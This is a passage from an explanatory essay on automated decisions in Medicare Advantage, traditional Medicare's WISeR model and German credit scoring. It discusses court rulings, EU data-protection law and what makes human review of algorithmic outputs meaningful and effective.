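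Insurers can also lower the rate of successful appeals without making fewer mistakes. In late 2022 and early 2023, UnitedHealthcare employees discussed using machine learning to identify denials that patients were likely to appeal. They said they wanted to make the right decision earlier. If the company took more care only with those cases, it would lose fewer appeals without helping patients who were unlikely to appeal.

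A patient who wins an appeal may soon face another denial. Gary Bent, a retired physics professor recovering from brain surgery, had two denials overturned, but naviHealth issued a third a few days later and he lost that appeal. His wife said he went home with a fever and was back in the hospital the next day with meningitis. Appeals could also count against staff, because they typically added several days to a stay and managers wanted to know why the patient had not been ready to leave.

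### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

Former patients and the families of deceased patients filed the class action in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. They allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgment and disciplined employees who departed from the tool's predictions.

In February 2025, the court let the patients pursue claims for breach of contract (Clough, 2025, *UnitedHealth Can't Escape All Claims In AI Denial Suit*). Such a ruling decides only whether a claim could proceed if the allegations were true. According to the parties' *Joint Status Report* (2025), UnitedHealth has kept in reserve its arguments that federal Medicare law overrides all the claims, that the patients sued the wrong party, and that they had not completed the required appeals. If the last argument succeeded, most patients would find it hard to sue, because so few appeal at all.

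On March 9, 2026, a judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over most of the internal records that the plaintiffs wanted. According to Herman (2026), they include documents about how naviHealth trained and assessed employees on nH Predict, the membership of an internal "AI review board", and the identities of everyone who issued denials. The Senate's denial rates cannot show whether UnitedHealth designed the technology to override doctors, but Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* says these records should help show it.

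In May, the court reset the deadlines for gathering evidence and for deciding whether the case can proceed as a class action (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026)). UnitedHealth then asked to add a "filed-rate" defense, which limits damages that would in effect change a price regulators have approved. The plaintiffs objected that the deadline had passed more than a year earlier (*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026)). On September 4, UnitedHealth Group filed its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), which suggests that the court allowed at least some changes.

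None of these rulings found that nH Predict decided anyone's coverage. The 90 percent error rate is also still an allegation, although social media posts presented it as breaking news in September 2026 (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*).

### The federal rule on individual circumstances

In 1987, a federal judge ruled in *Fox v. Bowen* that nursing home patients were entitled to an individual assessment of their need for physical therapy. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, applied the same principle to algorithms in a rule that took effect in January 2024. Medicare Advantage insurers must use each patient's circumstances to decide whether care is necessary, and cannot rely on software that ignores those circumstances. CMS confirmed in a February 2024 memo that insurers may still use AI to help predict a length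 of stay.

The rule would clearly prohibit an automatic cutoff on day 17, but it is less clear how it applies to a case manager who considers the patient's circumstances but has a target to meet. The subcommittee criticized CMS for not explaining how insurers should stop a prediction from influencing the reviewer, and recommended that the committees overseeing prior authorization at each insurer write rules to prevent this. Forbidding insurers to evaluate staff by how closely stays match predictions would be more direct.

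### AI review in traditional Medicare

On January 1, 2026, CMS brought a similar review to traditional Medicare through the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model. It covers more than a dozen procedures, including steroid injections for back pain, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Six technology companies use AI to help review requests for advance approval. Providers don't have to submit these requests, according to AAMC's *CMMI Releases New Prior Authorization Model for Medicare*, but the companies can also review claims before Medicare pays them.

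The companies receive a percentage of the savings. According to Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*, the Government Accountability Office found that CMS calculates their pay from "requests that did not result in a paid claim". CMS believes this will not encourage unjustified denials, because it monitors for them and can cut a company's pay or remove the company from the program (DLA Piper (2026)).

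A company also loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, but this is a weak deterrent if few patients appeal. If patients appealed 10 percent of denials and won 80 percent of those appeals, the company would lose its payment for 8 percent of its denials.

A licensed clinician must sign every denial, but not every approval. On paper, this makes denying care more work than approving it. The rule for Polish caseworkers did the opposite, because they had to explain their decisions only when they disagreed with the computer. But naviHealth's physicians also made the final decision on every denial, and a signature alone does not amount to meaningful human review.

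Early problems led CMS to send letters to four of the six companies between January and March about backlogs, missing paperwork and questionable patterns of denials. The letters became public because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for records. Cohen (2026) writes for the group in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* that the documents reveal widespread delays and reports of harm to patients. Terzo (2026) reports in *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare’s New AI Review* that the documents include 5,944 denials and an 83-day wait. The number of denials is hard to interpret without the number of requests.

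WISeR reduced use of the targeted procedures. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarizes a study by Neprash and Barnett of the program's first six months. Compared with other states, use of steroid injections into the spine fell by about 15 percent and use of the other targeted services fell by about 20 percent. Use of services outside the program did not change significantly, so a general decline in medical care is an unlikely explanation.

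The reduction could be good or bad for patients. CMS chose procedures that often do little good, but some people benefit from them. Doctors may also have stopped requesting a procedure because of the paperwork, and those cases would not appear in any count of denials or appeals. To find out whether WISeR mainly prevented waste, researchers would need to know what happened to patients who went without the procedures.

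CMS plans to run the model until the end of 2031, in two three-year agreement periods. It will therefore have a chance to change the payment formula or end the model when the first period finishes at the end of 2028.

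## The SCHUFA judgment and the duty of human review

UnitedHealth's defense is that nH Predict only guides the people who make the decisions. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau, similarly argued that the lenders who buy its scores make the decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, rejected that argument in December 2023. It held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily enough on the score, even though the lender formally decides.

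EU law restricts decisions that a computer makes alone. This gives organizations a reason to involve a person before acting on a computer-generated score, and it raises the question of how much that person has to contribute to the decision.

### A refused loan

The dispute in the CJEU's *Case C‑634/21* (2023) began when a lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ, after SCHUFA had given it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its methods, but it treated the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

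OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The authority declined to act, so she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU how to interpret Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The CJEU reads this as a ban that applies even if nobody invokes it. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by EU or national law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. In each case, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

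### Why the score could be the decision

Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it significantly affects the person. SCHUFA's software calculated the score automatically. The CJEU found the word "decision" broad enough to cover the result of a credit assessment.

The effect on the applicant was harder to establish, because SCHUFA only supplies the score and the bank decides on the loan. The CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that an insufficient score leads banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". It concluded that producing a score is an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it.

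The judgment attaches duties to the company that knows how the score was calculated. Under a narrower reading, only the lender's refusal would count as a decision, so SCHUFA would not owe OQ an explanation of her score. The lender might owe her one but could not provide it, since it generally does not know how the bureau calculated it.

The judgment left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether an existing German provision authorized SCHUFA's scoring. That court had serious doubts, because the provision regulated how companies used scores but not how bureaus produced them. The judgment did not prohibit credit scores or find that SCHUFA had broken the law.

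### Proving that a lender relies on the score

SCHUFA's legal position now depends partly on how heavily lenders rely on its scores. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, points out that the CJEU took its description of this reliance from the Wiesbaden court. The CJEU did not examine lending data itself, and it set no percentage above which reliance counts as strong.

A high refusal rate among people with low scores is not conclusive evidence, because many of them may also have low incomes or large debts. Applicants near the lender's cut-off provide a better test. Suppose a bank's records look like this:

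| Score | Applications | Refusals | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far below the cut-off | 400 | 392 | 98% |
| Just below | 100 | 95 | 95% |
| Just above | 100 | 25 | 25% |

The jump from 25 to 95 percent at the cut-off shows that the score usually determines the bank's decision, even though the bank might have refused most people in the first row without seeing their scores. Albright used the same kind of evidence in Kentucky. The jump does not show that the bank is wrong to follow the score. A lender can draw strongly on an excellent score, and Article 22 applies whether or not that reliance is justified.

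A refused applicant has no access to such records, so the burden of proof matters. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall*, LG Bayreuth (2025), a regional court in Bavaria, presumed that a company that pays for a score relies on it, unless someone shows otherwise. Several higher courts required more proof from applicants.

On October 21, 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice made it easier for applicants to show that a credit score was decisive. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) explains that the applicant has to show that the bureau sent a company a score and that the company made an unfavorable decision around the same time. The court then presumes that the score was decisive unless the bureau casts doubt on this. Banks have a legal duty to assess creditworthiness themselves, but the court held that this duty does not establish how much weight they give the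 score in practice.

SCHUFA would probably need evidence from the lender to rebut the presumption, such as a file showing that an employee examined the applicant's income and gave independent reasons for the refusal. Evidence that the bank often approves people with low scores could also help. In the US, however, bank examiners may treat frequent overrides as a warning sign of discrimination.

Formally, SCHUFA won that appeal. ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reports that four cases went back to the court in Dresden for a new hearing. The Dresden court had considered it irrelevant whether the score harmed the applicant, but the Federal Court of Justice disagreed. A score that SCHUFA calculates only for the consumer and never sends to a company would therefore not trigger the right to an explanation.

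### What the bureau has to explain

A person who does not know why they were refused can ask for human review but has little to say in it. The CJEU dealt with this problem in February 2025, in a case about a €10-a-month phone contract. An Austrian phone company had turned down a customer because of an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The information the bureau later gave her suggested that her credit was very good.

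An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the credit bureau had not properly explained its assessment of the complainant. But the Vienna authority responsible for enforcing that ruling decided that the bureau had done enough, although the bureau had given her no further information. The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) confirmed that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that a company actually applied to their data.

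The explanation has to be concise and understandable, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. The CJEU suggested that it could be sufficient to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. For example, a bureau might write that the customer would have passed with one unpaid bill on file instead of two, so that she knows which entry to check.

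A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. The CJEU ruled that the GDPR does not allow a law like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

The German judgment of October 2026 concerned a table SCHUFA had sent a man in 2023, listing the scores it had given to companies about him. For inquiries from a single bank, his estimated probability of meeting his obligations ranged from 2.13 to 22.43 percent, without any explanation. According to Pfitzer, the court held that, if the scores counted as automated decisions, a list of data types rated between "++" and "--" was inadequate. SCHUFA would have to explain how it arrived at the ratings, how it weighted them against each other, and why the scores differed so much.

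### Germany's new law and SCHUFA's new score

Germany replaced the doubtful provision with Section 37a of its Federal Data Protection Act, which took effect on November 20, 2026. The section, whose text appears in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), permits automated scoring for contracts under certain conditions. Companies may not score minors or use data such as a person's name, age, sex, address, social media data or bank account transactions.

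On request, the company that produces a score must disclose the data and criteria it used, the weights of the most influential ones, how meaningful the score is, and who received it. People can also contest a decision based on a score and have a human decide instead.

The parliamentary committee assumed that the section would affect only about a dozen companies, and that handling challenges under this last right would cost them an extra €170,000 a year in total. If all of that went to staff, it would pay for about 2,900 hours of work at the €58.40 an hour that the committee used for information requests. The committee evidently expected few challenges, quick reviews, or both.

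In *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026), the Datenschutzkonferenz, the joint body of Germany's data protection authorities, stresses that the new section only creates an exception to Article 22, so companies still need a separate legal basis for processing the data. Article 22's exceptions for contracts and consent also remain. During the committee's debate, the AfD, an opposition party, predicted that borrowers would consent to the use of more data to get better terms. If lenders made such consent routine, the list of forbidden data would protect fewer people.

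The industry association Bitkom (2026) objected to a draft of the section for a different reason, saying that it failed to create legal certainty. Bitkom particularly opposed the complete ban on address data.

SCHUFA changed its scoring before the law took effect. IamExpat's *What are the new changes to Germany’s SCHUFA credit score system?* reports that on March 16, 2026, a new method replaced one with 250 criteria. SCHUFA calls the result "completely transparent" and says consumers and companies see the same score for the first time. That should prevent the kind of mismatch that confused the Austrian phone customer.

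But transparency does not make a score accurate or stable. The consumer federation vzbv (2026) collected complaints from people whose rating had dropped from very good to good or acceptable, although neither their finances nor their payment habits had changed. These complaints cannot show how common such drops were, since people whose rating improved had no reason to complain.

In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("transparency only when it hurts"), Hubrig (2026) warns against dismissing the October judgments as outdated because SCHUFA is replacing its old model. Under those judgments, people can demand an explanation of the calculation only after a score has harmed them. Section 37a does not mention a prior refusal, so it might help people who want to check their score before applying for a loan. But this is uncertain, because the data protection authorities think the section applies directly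 only to automated decisions under Article 22.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of situations in which automated decisions are lawful. The proposal would also clarify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it, which would make it easier for lenders to use the contract exception. German authorities were still applying the existing ban in late November 2026.

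### What counts as meaningful review

Human review has two legal functions under the GDPR. If a person contributes meaningfully before the decision, the decision is not solely automated and Article 22 does not apply. If the decision is solely automated but lawful, the person affected can ask for human review afterward. An organization might therefore add a reviewer mainly to avoid Article 22. European guidelines state that a company cannot escape the article by "fabricating human involvement".

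The guidelines give few details, so the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), drafted practical advice. The AP's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document, says reviewers should consider all relevant factors, including ones the algorithm did not use. If they are not free to do this, the decision may still count as solely automated. In one example, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late, and a reviewer notices that the worker had a dentist's appointment.

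The AP also asks whether reviewers can correct the data, how they can override the algorithm, and whether they know what the organization expects of them. It treats workload, timing, authority and training as separate parts of the design. As an example of what can go wrong, it describes an insurance intermediary that tells its reviewers not to favor policyholders too often. Those reviewers might not be free to decide, even with plenty of time and information.

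Another of its examples shows why disagreement can be difficult even without such an instruction. A recruiter thinks after an interview that a candidate lacks leadership, but an algorithm has given the candidate a 9. The impression is harder to put into words than the number, so the recruiter may start to doubt it. The AP does not assume that the recruiter is right, since human judgment can also reflect prejudice.

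The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, distinguishes between meaningful and effective oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Oversight is *meaningful* if the person is actively involved and in a position to improve decisions. It is *effective* if it prevents harm or makes decisions better. A reviewer could have every power the AP recommends and still miss most mistakes.

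The EDPS lists several assumptions that lead organizations to expect too much from reviewers. One is that people with the formal power to override a system will use it, when they may fear the consequences if the system turns out to be right. Caseworkers in Polish job centers, for example, could correct any profile but rarely did. Where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS proposes a "presumption of automation", under which the organization treats the system as if it were deciding alone. This resembles the CJEU's reasoning about lenders, but the EDPS offers it as practical advice, not as an interpretation of the law.

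The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include most AI that assesses people's creditworthiness. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse their output. Article 26 requires organizations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor how the systems work.

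These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. Until then, the GDPR is the main source of a right to human review. It also covers simple formulas that may not count as AI. Neither law specifies how long a review should take or forbids employers from penalizing staff whose overrides turn out badly.

### Green's objection and the reply

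Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and found two problems. First, people often cannot do what the policies require of them. They are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong, and their overrides can make decisions less accurate or less fair. Second, requiring oversight that does not work makes a flawed system look safe and lets the agency blame the employee who failed to catch an error.

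Green would require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to provide evidence that its staff can oversee it as planned. The public could then review the proposal and reject it.

The reply is that many of these failures come from poorly designed jobs. An employee who has two minutes, no access to the file and a manager who dislikes overrides will not catch many errors, but that is not evidence of how an employee with better working conditions would do. Allegheny County's call screeners could look up a family's original records, and they often noticed when a technical fault had produced the wrong score. The AP's recommendations and Article 26 are meant to create such conditions elsewhere.

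However, good conditions do not always make human review effective. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly at every level of experience, even though they had the images and the expertise to interpret them. Green can also cite the study by Angelova and colleagues, in which most bail judges made poor overrides, although judges have more authority than almost any other reviewer.

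### One review procedure, two versions

A specific procedure makes the disagreement easier to assess. Suppose a bank automatically refuses online loan applicants whose score falls below its cut-off, and 1,200 of them ask for a human decision each month. Two reviewers each have 140 hours a month for this work, which allows 14 minutes per request. The bank then considers increasing the number of reviewers to five, which would allow 35 minutes.

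| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Who may override | A team leader, if the reviewer recommends it | The reviewer; a second reviewer must agree above €10,000 |
| Time per request | 14 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Information | Score and application form | Also payslips, the main reasons for the score, and a call to the applicant |
| Record | Reasons only for overrides | Short reasons for every decision |
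| Risk to the reviewer | Defaults on overrides count in the annual appraisal | Managers check a random sample of approvals and refusals for sound reasoning |

One applicant has a low score because the credit bureau mistakenly recorded another person's unpaid bill as hers. Under the first version, the reviewer reads her complaint but cannot verify it. The reviewer can confirm the refusal without explanation, but approving the loan requires a written case, a team leader's consent and some personal risk. Under the revised version, the reviewer can call the applicant, ask for proof that the bill belongs to someone else, and approve the loan.

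The appraisal rule in the first version would discourage overrides even when they make money for the bank. Suppose the bank profits from a group of loans as long as fewer than 8 percent default. A reviewer who approves 200 loans a year, of which 6 percent default, has made the bank a profit but has 12 defaults on record, while a colleague who refuses all 200 applicants has none.

By the AP's standards, the first version is probably not meaningful, because reviewers see little beyond what the software already used and cannot decide for themselves. The revised version probably is meaningful. To test whether it is also effective, the bank could prepare 200 files in which the refusal rests on a known error and 200 in which the refusal is sound, and send half of each kind through each version.

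| Possible result | Wrong refusals overturned, first version | Wrong refusals overturned, revised version | Sound refusals overturned, revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better conditions work | 30 of 100 | 75 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Reviewers still miss errors | 30 of 100 | 35 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Reviewers only become more lenient | 30 of 100 | 75 of 100 | 70 of 100 |

The first result would support the reply to Green, and the other two would support Green. The bank could not tell the first result from the third by the override rate alone, since it would rise in both. The bank would have to mix the test files in with real requests, because reviewers who know they are being tested are likely to be more careful.

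Even the first result would not fully answer Green's objection. Reviewers see one applicant at a time, so they might never notice that the score underrates a whole group, such as people who recently moved to Germany. They also see only the applicants who ask for a review, so if the bank refuses 10,000 applicants a month, 8,800 of the refusals never reach a reviewer. Yet the bank could tell customers and regulators that everyone has access to a human decision, and face less pressure to correct the score or the cut-off.

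The bank's reviewer also cannot correct the credit bureau's records. The woman with the wrong bill might get this loan, but the next lender could refuse her for the same reason. She would have to ask the bureau separately to correct its data, and it normally has a month to respond. Germany's federal government told members of parliament that it has no findings on how many bureau entries are wrong or unlawful (Bundesregierung, *Auskunfteien und ihre Folgen für Verbraucherinnen und Verbraucher*, 2026).

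The revised version also costs more, because it needs 8,400 hours a year at this one bank, almost three times the hours that the German committee's cost estimate would cover across all the companies it had in mind. A bank that finds this too expensive could improve the score to reduce the number of requests, or send borderline applicants to a person before refusing them. If the test showed that reviewers miss most errors even with 35 minutes, hiring more of them would waste money, and Green's approach would require the bank to stop the automatic refusals until it had a safeguard that worked.
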